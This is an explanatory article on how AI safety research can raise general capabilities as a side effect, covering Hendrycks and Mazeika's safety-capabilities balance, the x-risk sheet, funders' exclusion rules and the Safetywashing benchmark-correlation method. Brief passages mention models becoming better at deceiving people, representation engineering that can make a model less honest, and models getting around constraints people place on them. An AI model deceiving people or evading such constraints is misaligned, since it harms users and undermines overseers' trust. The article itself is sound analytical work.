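# Measuring how much individual AI safety results advance general capabilities

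## What a capability externality is

A capability externality is a gain in an AI model's general capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. Economists use the word externality for an effect on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke drifting over nearby houses. In AI safety, research meant to make models more honest, harder to attack or easier to oversee may also make them better at reasoning, coding or planning. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) set out the idea in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They were concerned that researchers working to reduce these risks could bring them closer by making AI more capable. Several groups have since tried to measure the effect.

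Most of those attempts rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so anyone can use it to compare models. Some benchmarks are exams in school and university subjects, and others require working computer code. Researchers also use benchmarks to turn a vague property into a number. To train a model towards truthfulness, for instance, they must first decide which questions to ask it and which answers count as true. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an essay on which safety problems will remain as models grow, separates diagnostic benchmarks, which show whether a model has crossed some threshold of ability, from "hill-climbing" benchmarks, whose scores researchers try to raise. Externalities are mostly a problem with hill-climbing benchmarks, because work that raises one score may also improve other abilities.

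A safety metric is meant to measure a safety property, such as the share of attacks a model withstands or how often it states something it has internally marked as false. General capabilities are how well a model does across ordinary tasks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and planning. Hendrycks and Mazeika restrict the term to typical tasks, environments and problems because, according to the no free lunch theorem in learning theory, no method beats the others on average over every task that mathematics can define. Skill in a single application, such as climate modelling, is too narrow to count as a general capability.

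### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the externality with a graph that plots three models by general capabilities and score on a safety metric. A researcher starts with model A and wants to improve its safety score. One method produces model B, which has a better safety score than A but is no more capable. Another method produces model C, which has a better safety score and is also more capable than A. C's gain in general capabilities is the externality.

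Suppose model A scores 60 on a broad exam and 50 on an honesty test. Applying one method to it produces model B, which scores 60 and 70, and applying another produces model C, which scores 75 and 70. A paper that reported only the honesty test would show the same 20-point gain for both methods, even though the second also made the model considerably more capable.

That extra strength can be good or bad, depending on how the model uses it. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow an old distinction from moral philosophy between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of language models, which get better at avoiding harmful answers as they become more capable, but may also get better at deceiving people. So C could be safer or more dangerous than B overall,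 and we can't tell which from the honesty score alone.

Methods like C are common. One common safety goal is to teach a model what people want from it, which companies do by collecting users' judgements of its summaries, answers and code. But users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to satisfy them learns, in part, to be smarter. Truthfulness is similar. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into accuracy (the model's beliefs are correct), calibration (its confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty (it reports what it believes). Accuracy is simply a capability, and they advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty instead.

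Work that improves general capabilities can also improve safety metrics. Pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large amount of data, makes models more accurate and improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. A researcher's motive is therefore a poor guide to what the research does. A safety team can end up doing capabilities research unintentionally, just as someone who cares only about accuracy can raise a safety metric.

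### Differential progress

If safety scores tend to rise as models get stronger, a rise in a safety score is weak evidence that safety research has achieved anything. Differential progress is the part of the improvement that rising capabilities would not have produced anyway. In the invented example, suppose that models with no special training in honesty gain four points on the honesty test for every three they gain on the exam. Model C gained fifteen points on the exam, so we would expect it to gain twenty in honesty. It gained exactly that, so its differential progress is zero. Model B also gained twenty points in honesty, but the trend accounts for none of them, so its differential progress is twenty points.

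The idea comes from a proposal about technology in general. In his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Too many independent powers could develop it, and for something like a self-replicating weapon, a single breach of a ban might be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. Bostrom therefore called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from other technologies. Vaccines and antiviral drugs should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology before the means of attack. Bostrom considered a development that helps offence and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless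 it is made by a country one has reason to trust.

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* states the principle more briefly: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." In one of Sandberg's examples, vaccines could in principle have come before long sea voyages, and the New World would then have escaped massive pandemics.

Hendrycks and Mazeika applied this reasoning to individual pieces of research instead of whole technologies, which made the good and the harmful harder to separate. A government can fund a vaccine without funding a weapon because they are separate objects. In AI, the safety property and the dangerous ability are in the same model, and one training run often changes both. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to measure the effect on capabilities and report it beside the safety result, a rule the next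 section discusses.

### Benchmarks, methods and findings

When people speak of "the capability externality of safety research", the research may be a benchmark, a method or a finding. Each needs a different kind of test.

Models may score better on a safety benchmark simply because they are more capable. Researchers can test for this without training new models by ranking a set of existing ones by general capability and by benchmark score, then checking how closely the two rankings agree. If they agree closely, a company can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which critics call safetywashing.

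A method is something a developer does to a model, such as a training procedure, a filter on its answers or an edit to its internals. The natural test is to compare the same model's general capabilities before and after the method is applied. The graph of A, B and C is about methods.

A safety result can be a finding that doesn't change any model. Suppose a team wants to monitor language models and discovers an internal signal that appears when a model loses track of a long calculation. A before-and-after test would show no externality because there is no changed model to test. But another team could read the paper, reward models for recovering when the signal appears, and end up with a much better reasoner. Spillover is the capability progress that others make by using the ideas in a safety result, and it may take years to show.

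A conclusion about a benchmark, a method or a finding does not carry over to the other two. Scores on a truthfulness benchmark may correlate closely with general capability across dozens of models, yet a particular method may raise the score purely by making a model more honest. A method that leaves capabilities unchanged may also rest on an insight that other people use for a very different purpose. The rest of the text covers benchmarks first, then methods, then findings.

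Findings are now the most urgent case because AI agents produce safety results faster than people can read them. An automated finding is a safety result produced with little human work. A person or program has to triage these findings, doing a quick first sort to decide which get closer review and perhaps which to hold back. Computing power is also a constraint. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* warns that once AI systems automate AI research, safety work may have only a small compute budget, and that researchers could waste it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

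Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a May 2026 meeting held to attract enough investment for safety research to keep pace with advancing capabilities. Safety work with large capability externalities makes this public commitment harder to meet because it also speeds up capabilities.

### The alignment tax and misuse risk

An alignment tax is the capability lost, or the extra computing time or money needed, when using a safety method. If a third method turned model A into a model that scored 70 for honesty but only 55 on the exam, the five lost points would be a tax. In this simple case, the tax and the externality are the same measurement with opposite signs, but exam scores would not measure a tax in computing time or money.

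*Capabilities ∩ alignment research* objects to treating safety and capability as rivals, as talk of a tax does, and points to past and present research that advances both. Hendrycks and Mazeika also want taxes to fall, because developers are more likely to include a safety feature if they give up little by doing so. They want researchers to reduce the tax towards zero and, if they are being cautious, to stop there. What counts as zero depends on which model is the baseline. A new method that restores the five lost points makes the taxed model more capable, but only as capable as model A was at the start.

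Misuse risk is harder to distinguish from a capability externality, because both can be unwelcome effects of a safety method. But a method can raise misuse risk without making the model more capable. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider future systems that surpass humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. A person can carry out a long plan through such a system only if it reliably does what that person wants, and many alignment techniques are meant to make models do what people want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that these techniques therefore plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, even as they lower the risk that the system pursues goals of its own.

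One of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's examples is representation engineering, in which a developer inserts chosen patterns into a model's internal activations to change its behavior. This can make the model more honest, but the same procedure can also make it less honest. Neither change teaches the model anything new about chemistry or computer security, so a test of general capabilities might show no change even if the model became more dangerous. Unlike a test score, the danger also depends on what access people have to the model. Anyone who can type to a model can try to talk it out of its safeguards, but representation engineering requires access to its activations, which only the developer has if the model is closed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the tradeoff is avoidable in principle, because some alignment work could leave misuse risk unchanged.

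The boundary between misuse risk and externality is a little blurred, because some lists of general capabilities include carrying out clear instructions. Under those lists, making a model more obedient would count as an externality.

### Whether capability gains are bad

A capability externality is not necessarily a harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that humanity will eventually need them to reach its full potential. They argue for avoiding externalities because greater capability has mixed effects on safety and many other people already work on it. A safety researcher who advances capability therefore contributes something of doubtful value that would probably have arrived anyway.

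Others think even this is too much to ask. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, against arguments that its overall effect was negative. The main argument for such work is that refusing all of it means giving up some of the more realistic routes to safety, perhaps for only a small delay in capabilities. Much of what makes a model safer also makes it more useful, because customers do not want an unreliable or erratic product.

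A bolder position is that more capable models are good for safety. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures, including how well they comply with their developers' written specifications, but that this improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. Bostrom, who introduced the field's principle of slowing dangerous technologies, wanted superintelligence early because it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which the world was exposed to risks from other new technologies. Despite its warnings, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* describes the ideal training method as one that improves as many safety properties as possible along with capability.

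The usual reply is that speed and safety are separate matters. If very capable systems do turn out to understand that they must not harm people, they will understand it whenever they arrive. Building them sooner gains nothing, because the weaker systems before them could not have taken over. On this view, the question is how safe a system is when it reaches a given level of ability. The reply is weaker for ordinary accidents. A smarter system is less likely to crash a car or misread a military crisis, so improving it earlier saves lives.

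Much of the disagreement is about how much additional safety would justify bringing more powerful systems forward by a month. Somebody who thinks that month would be very harmful will reject model C even if its honesty score is well above B's, while somebody who sees almost no harm in it will hardly care about the externality. We can measure the safety gain and the acceleration, but weighing them against each other requires a view about what the most capable systems will do.

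## The balance between safety and capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers who claim to have made AI safer should report both how much their method improved a safety metric and how much it changed general capabilities. They use the term "safety-capabilities balance" for how these two results compare. Readers can't tell from the safety score alone whether a method like the one that produced model C reduced the total risk.

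The researcher first measures the method's effect on the safety metric, such as a classifier's accuracy under attack, and then its effect on "correlates of general capabilities", which are scores that tend to rise with overall ability. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested the reward an agent earns in Atari video games and a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet was a sensible choice because models that do well on it usually do well on many other visual tasks. A language model would need other tests. With both results, the researcher can judge whether safety improved by more than it would have by default. A more cautious researcher can also check that the capability scores hardly changed.

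Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a method *can be used* to increase general capabilities, a broader question than whether it did so in one experiment. A single team can measure only part of this, by comparing scores before and after applying the method.

### Anomaly detection and truthfulness

The worked example is anomaly detection. An anomaly detector flags inputs unlike a model's training data so that a person can review them or the system can act cautiously. If a classifier trained on photographs of animals receives an X-ray, a good detector gives the X-ray a higher anomaly score than it would give a photograph of a dog. The usual metric is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

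Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted classifiers by their ImageNet accuracy and their AUROC for detecting anomalies. Models with no special detection method lie near a rising line, so more accurate classifiers tend to be better at spotting anomalies. A method that only makes a classifier more accurate moves it further along this line, and the classifier is no safer than expected at its new accuracy. Other methods can move a model above the line by improving detection while accuracy stays roughly the same. Even perfect ImageNet accuracy would correspond to an AUROC of only about 88%, so a nearly perfect detector will require methods that improve detection at a given accuracy.

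One method targets detection directly by showing the detector a varied set of real outliers during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019) that this greatly improves detection of kinds of anomaly absent from the training set.

Truthfulness is harder to plot because a truthfulness score partly measures accuracy, which is a capability. Splitting truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty helps separate safety gains from capability gains. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and states 90% confidence in every answer. Training that lowers its stated confidence to 60% fixes its calibration on these questions without adding any correct answers, so it counts as a safety gain. Teaching the model enough facts to get 80 right improves its accuracy, which counts as a capability gain.

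Improving a model's honesty can count as progress in both safety and capabilities. If a model internally represents the right answers to some exam questions but gives wrong ones, training it to give the answers it represents will raise its score without adding to its knowledge.

### The x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire, the x-risk (existential risk) sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own papers. Of its fifteen questions, 9 to 14 are about the balance between safety and capabilities. The table gives shortened versions of these, with Hendrycks and Mazeika's answers for a well-known paper on adversarial training.

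| Question | What the researcher has to answer | Answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Overview | How does the work help safety more than general capabilities? | It makes models harder to attack, lowers their ordinary accuracy and makes training much more expensive |
| 10. Red teaming | How might the work speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer? | This method does not, but other work on adversarial training has improved language models |
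| 11. General tasks | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | Box left empty |
| 12. General goals | Does it help with broad aims such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness? | Box left empty |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | In people, does general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predict this skill? | Box left empty |
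| 14. Safety via capabilities | Does safety improve together with other capabilities, or because of them? | Box left empty |

The easiest way to answer question 9 is to show a safety gain with no appreciable externality, and Hendrycks and Mazeika encourage researchers to add what would change their minds. Question 10 is meant to make researchers play devil's advocate. A tick on 11 or 12 is evidence of an externality, but not decisive. Question 13 is based on humans, the one kind of general intelligence we already know well. If a skill goes with general ability in humans, it may do so in models too, though this is a guess that researchers can make without running a model. A tick on 14 counts against the work because, in Hendrycks and Mazeika's view, safety researchers already have plenty to study without advancing capabilities first.

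The adversarial training paper is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Madry, Makelov, Schmidt and colleagues. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing an image slightly. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the most damaging change within a set distance of the original image, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. Hendrycks and Mazeika connect this to a danger from future AI systems, which may pursue a high score from another model that stands in for human wishes. A strong optimizer will find the flaws in that model much as an attacker would, so a scoring model that can withstand attack will be harder to exploit.

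Adversarial training is close to ideal by the standard of questions 9 to 14, because it lowers capability. But Hendrycks and Mazeika also tick question 8, which covers methods that trade off strongly against general capabilities or economic usefulness. They note that most image classifiers in real use don't use adversarial training, because it lowers accuracy, takes more computing time and is awkward to implement. Even a method with no capabilities externality doesn't reduce much risk if hardly anyone adopts it.

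In their answer to question 10, Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss other researchers' use of adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. They call this a one-off with little room for further gains, and they leave boxes 11 and 12 empty because it was not part of the paper. They may well be right, but no measurement on the original classifiers could have shown it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika are similarly lenient with one of their own papers, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), which introduced 25 text adventure games with moral labels on the player's actions. To finish the experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika disclose this under question 10 as a contribution to capabilities research. Question 12 lists efficiency as one of its aims, yet they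 leave that box empty too, on the grounds that other tools already offered similar speedups. Almost any researcher could make the same argument about their own work. The sheet is useful for getting researchers to disclose side effects, but it lets researchers who want to publish a paper judge how much its side effects matter.

### Ratio, excess or ban

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to improve "a safety-capabilities ratio", to improve safety by more than would have happened by default, and, if they are being especially careful, to avoid externalities altogether. These three descriptions of the aim are not just stronger and weaker versions of one rule, because the same methods can rank differently under each.

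Three hypothetical methods are tested on the same model with the same two tests, one for safety and one for capability. Across ordinary models, the safety score rises by 0.5 points for each point of capability. The ratio is a method's safety gain divided by its capability gain. The excess is its safety gain minus the gain expected from that trend. Method Y gains 10 points in safety and 5 in capability, so its excess is 10 − (0.5 × 5) = 7.5.

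| Method | Safety | Capability | Ratio | Excess over trend | Ban on externalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +4 | +1 | 4 | 3.5 | Fails |
| Y | +10 | +5 | 2 | 7.5 | Fails |
| Z | +3 | −1 | Meaningless | 3.5 | Passes |

X has the best ratio, Y has the largest excess, and only Z survives the ban.

The ratio would be the right rule for someone who had to keep capability gains within a fixed limit. If the field could tolerate five more points of capability, and researchers could find five methods like X whose effects added up, they would gain 20 points of safety, compared with 10 from Y. But a researcher usually has only one method like X and can't repeat its gains.

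The ratio is also misleading when it is negative or when the change in capability is close to zero. Z's ratio is −3, but a method that lowered safety by three points and raised capability by one would also get −3. A method that raised safety by three points and lowered capability by three would get −1, which looks better than Z's ratio even though the method is worse. If capability doesn't change, the ratio is undefined. If the change is small, a slight measurement error can greatly alter the ratio. For example, if X's true capability gain were half a point, its ratio would be 8.

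One could divide the model's whole scores instead of the gains. If the original model scored 60 for capability and 50 for safety, X would give 54/61, or about 0.89, Z would give 0.90 and Y 0.92, so Y now comes first and X last. But this order depends on the starting scores. If the original model had scored 20 for safety, X would rank slightly ahead of Z.

The excess, which is the same quantity as differential progress, still works when the numbers are negative. However, it rewards methods for making a model less capable, and Z ties with X because it gets half a point for this. A method that left safety unchanged and lowered capability by ten points would have an excess of 5. The resulting model would be safer than the usual model of its reduced capability, but few developers would want it.

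A deeper problem with the excess is that it penalizes capability, subtracting 0.5 safety points for each capability point, and the trend is an odd basis for the size of that penalty. The trend describes how the two scores have moved together in past models, which is unrelated to how much harm an extra point of capability does.

Suppose a method's value is its safety gain minus *p* times its capability gain, where *p* is a constant weight. Then X is worth 4 − *p*, Y is worth 10 − 5*p* and Z is worth 3 + *p*. Y is the best of the three until *p* reaches about 1.17, and after that Z is. X beats Y only when *p* is above 1.5, where Z beats both. So X, the method with the best ratio of safety gain to capability gain, is not the best choice at any constant weight.

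A ban on capability gains avoids the need to weigh them against safety or compare them with a trend, but it gives Y no credit for its ten points. Hendrycks and Mazeika use softer wording. They speak of minimal externalities and improvements "approximately orthogonal" to general capabilities, and X might pass on those terms if a one-point change is small enough to ignore. Defenders of the stricter rule accept that the balance is what ultimately matters, but argue that it is a poor guide for choosing projects, because researchers who face competition and would enjoy building an impressive model will overestimate the safety they gain in return. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish what makes an action right from the procedure people should use to decide.

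These comparisons assume that the safety points measure the same property. If X's four points are AUROC and Y's ten are the share of attacks that a model withstands, their ratios and excesses are in different units, and nobody can rank them without deciding how much each property matters. Points on a single test aren't always equal either. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend counting reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Going from 50% to 90% adds 40 points but only 0.7 nines, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point but one nine. The second improvement may matter more for a failure that could happen thousands of times or that nobody could recover from.

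### Objections and replies

Some researchers say they have to advance capabilities in order to study safety, because certain long-term problems appear only in models that can reason well. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can be studied already, and that safety researchers can let others build stronger models and then use those models for their own work. Starting early on a problem that requires a stronger model also gains less than it seems to, because the easy discoveries will still be available once such a model exists. The case for accepting some capabilities externalities would be stronger if safety researchers ran out of problems they could study on existing models.

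Some teams also argue that they must get ahead of everyone else because they believe their motives are the best in the field. Hendrycks and Mazeika strongly doubt that anyone could reliably keep a large lead. Even if a team could, it might reduce risk more by putting the same resources into safety.

The objection that others will make the same advance anyway was already in circulation during the debate over releasing GPT-2. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a forum post from that time, describes a rough consensus that safety researchers in mainstream machine learning needn't worry much about their effect on capabilities. The best argument for this was that somebody else would probably do the same thing within about six months. The post mostly accepts the argument, and reports that others soon carried out projects that had been set aside for fear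 of advancing capabilities. It also warns that the consensus might be motivated reasoning by people who wanted to continue their research, and proposes that one to four people spend up to two years on a systematic study, since apparently nobody had attempted one.

Critics and defenders of the ban also disagree about what counts as an externality. Work on honesty and robustness makes AI products more valuable even when the model is no better at reasoning, so critics conclude that almost any successful safety work will have externalities. Defenders answer that commercial value differs from general capability. They concede that a safer product may attract investment and bring powerful systems closer, but they expect this to matter much less than direct work on capabilities. They also point out that public discussion of AI risk could attract investment too. The defenders' narrower definition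 has a practical advantage, because benchmarks can measure changes in general capabilities but not how much investment a result will bring into the field.

### How much externalities should weigh

Even a real externality may be too small to affect which projects are worth doing. One estimate, made in a forum debate, multiplies three numbers:

- *A* is the number of people working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers, put at 1% or 10% depending on how broadly one defines the work.
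- *B* is how much those people accelerate capabilities if they ignore externalities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The guess is 10%.
- *C* is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. The guess is 10.

With the larger value of *A*, a year of safety research brings capabilities forward by 10% of 10% of a year, or about four days. If each of those days does ten times as much harm as a day of safety research does good, the total harm offsets about 37 days of safety research, or a tenth of the year's benefit. With the smaller value of *A*, it offsets a hundredth, so externalities would cancel between 1% and 10% of the value of safety work.

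Setting *C* at 10 treats safety research as one of many activities that reduce the risk, but in the calculation only capabilities research brings powerful AI closer. Better chips, growing investment in computing power and experience with products also bring it closer. Allowing for these lowers the estimate further, to around 1%.

However, avoiding topics that might advance capabilities would also harm safety research. If safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would crowd into the remaining ones and get diminishing returns there. By the same estimate, this would do two to four times as much damage as shrinking all safety work by 30%. On these numbers, a strict ban would do far more harm than good.

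Most of the disagreement is about *B*, which nobody in the exchange measured. Many people in the safety community apparently put it nearer 100%, and nearer 1,000% for the best alignment work. At 100%, externalities would cancel between a tenth and all of the value of safety research, and at 1,000% they would outweigh it up to tenfold. Those who think *B* is high argue that safety researchers have unusually original ideas about how advanced systems might work, usually citing training on human feedback. Those who think it is low reply that clever ideas have contributed less to progress than spending more on larger models.

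The calculation also uses an average, so it is a better argument against abandoning whole topics than against checking individual results. If 99 of 100 equally valuable safety results had no effect on capabilities and the other had a *B* of 1,000%, the average would be 10%, as in the estimate, and the field as a whole would do far more good than harm. But that one result would do between one and ten times as much harm as good, so a test that could identify it would be worth having.

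### Funders' rules

Some funders' conditions include a version of this balance. For example, the US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million programme run with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, excluded proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

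This is narrower than a ban on externalities, because it rules out safety gains that come from capability but allows capability gains that come from safety work. In the invented example, the trend accounts for only 2.5 of Y's ten points, so Y would presumably qualify despite having the largest externality of the three. The National Science Foundation would have rejected a method if the trend accounted for its entire safety gain. Proposals had to cover the system's components, the rationale, a safety plan and a way to validate the safety properties, but applicants did not have to estimate their effect on general capabilities. The programme, whose call is now closed, also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which would probably have ruled out adversarial training, the method with the clean x-risk sheet.

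The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit where Hendrycks works, applied the idea to benchmarks. Its *$250K in Prizes* announced a competition that opened in March 2024, with Hendrycks among the judges. Entries had to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", so that the competition would encourage progress in safety without also encouraging general advances.

A more recent rule comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact. In June 2026 it launched a $10 million call for proposals with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers grants of up to $1 million for work on the risks that arise when many people's AI agents interact. The foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, including at cooperating in general, without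 a clear safety motivation. It also rules out any proposal whose main contribution is a system that performs better at some task and whose safety analysis is secondary, "regardless of framing".

Reviewers have to judge a project's main purpose to apply this criterion, so a project sincerely aimed at safety could still pass even if it also advanced capabilities a lot. Some of these projects may fail another of the call's criteria, which requires applicants to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem themselves. That is difficult for work that would obviously make agents more useful.

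Other safety funding comes with no such condition. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, which sets out the funder's priorities for 2026, excludes near-term product engineering and generic capability evaluations with no clear link to safety, but not safety work that makes models more capable. It also invites research on part of the problem, namely whether giving models a richer understanding of the world makes them more robust or mainly makes them better at getting around the constraints people place on them.

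## How closely safety benchmarks track general capability

A funder that wants to reject safety gains which come only from capability needs a way to recognise them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a method for doing this with benchmarks. They rank a set of existing models (the model panel) by general capability and again by safety score, then measure how closely the two rankings agree. Hendrycks, who had earlier asked researchers to report the safety-capabilities balance, contributed the idea.

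### The origin of "safetywashing"

The word comes from "greenwashing", which means misleadingly presenting a company or product as better for the environment than it is. A forum post, also titled *Safetywashing*, proposed using the word when people present their projects as more helpful to AI alignment than they are. The post compares this to the oil company Chevron's promotion of a two-acre butterfly preserve in California, which costs little to maintain but reportedly featured in many millions of dollars' worth of television advertising. Its AI example is a company that set out to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The post probably didn't coin the word, since one commenter remembered hearing it often among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

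Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" narrowly, to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. This need not be deliberate. Readers tend to assume that anything a well-known safety team publishes is safety research. A company under public pressure may report safety scores that rise with capability, and a researcher applying for a grant may describe capabilities work in safety terms. One of Ren and colleagues' examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions test ordinary reading comprehension, because the text gives the answer. BBQ includes them as a contrast to the ambiguous questions that test for bias, but Google DeepMind has reported scores on them as safety results.

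A later paper, *Safety Washing*, uses the term more broadly, for the systematic overestimation of models' safety by current evaluations.

### The capabilities score

Ranking models by general capability requires a single score for each model. Ren and colleagues collected the results of 27 base models and 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks. Base models have only been pretrained, while chat models have also been trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. The benchmarks include exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), medical questions (MedQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and several tests of common sense.

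The results form a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ren and colleagues standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A standardised score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the panel's average on every benchmark. Without this step, benchmarks with widely spread scores would count for more than those with tightly bunched ones.

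They then use principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many related measurements with a few numbers. With only two benchmarks, one could plot each model as a dot on a graph, with a benchmark on each axis. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, so the dots would form a long diagonal cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is the best single-number summary of its two scores. The calculation is the same for twelve benchmarks, with twelve axes instead of two.

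The result is a weighted sum. If *z* is a model's standardised score on a benchmark and *w* is the benchmark's weight, then

capabilities score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

The analysis finds the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible across the panel, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. For two benchmarks whose scores tend to rise together, both weights are about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on one benchmark and half a standard deviation above on the other would score 0.71 × 1.5, or about 1.06.

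Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B had the highest capabilities score, 4.85. Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, and the smallest version of Qwen-1.5 scored lowest, at −7.56. The scores are relative to the panel's average, which is set at zero, so they have no meaning outside the panel. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results and 78.3% in the base models'. With twelve unrelated benchmarks and a large panel, it would explain only about 8%, so one number captures much, but not all, of how these models differ.

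### From the score to a correlation

Ren and colleagues reverse some safety metrics so that a higher number always means a safer model. For instance, they turn the share of attacks that succeed into the share that fail. The capabilities correlation is then the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and the safety score across the panel. Spearman's method ignores the scores themselves and compares only the models' ranks. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, the correlation is

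ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table gives a worked example with two invented safety tests, P and Q, and five models, where rank 1 is the best.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Rank on P | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | |
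| *d*² for P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Rank on Q | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | |
| *d*² for Q | 9 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 26 |

With five models, the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120. The correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8 for P and 1 − 156/120 = −0.3 for Q. Ren and colleagues write these as percentages, 80% and −30%. On P, models only swap places with their neighbours, so its ranking stays close to the capability ranking. On Q, the fourth most capable model is the safest and the most capable one ranks second to last.

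Because ranks ignore the size of differences, a safety benchmark could have a correlation of 100% even if the best model scored only one point above the worst, which would give a developer little to advertise. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, which is how much the safety score rises with the capabilities score. They consider a benchmark most open to safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high.

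Ren and colleagues also calculate a compute correlation, which replaces the capabilities score with the computation used to train each model. Where developers have not published this figure, the researchers estimate it as six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of training text. A parameter is an internal number that training adjusts, and a token is a word or piece of a word. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text would need about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The researchers found or estimated figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. This check doesn't depend on which capability benchmarks they chose. It usually gives a similar answer, because the capabilities score closely follows training compute, with a correlation of 96.5% among base models.

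Ren and colleagues give reference points for judging whether a correlation is high. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams that test similar skills, correlate at 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average across the chat models. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low, which leaves a middle range without a clear label.

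The 67.5% correlation and the 70.8% from the principal component analysis give almost the same information. If every pair of the twelve benchmarks had a correlation of exactly 67.5%, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70.2%, of the variance.

The twelve capability benchmarks that helped produce the capabilities score are a closer comparison for a safety benchmark. Their correlations with the score range from 61.5% for MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, to 89.7% for MedQA, and average about 83%. A safety benchmark with a correlation of 80% would therefore correlate with the score about as strongly as a typical capability benchmark does.

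### Results for 2024 chat models

The table shows some of Ren and colleagues' results for chat models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

| Benchmark | What a high score reflects | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
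| ANLI | Drawing correct inferences from text that fooled older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, in another model's judgement | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
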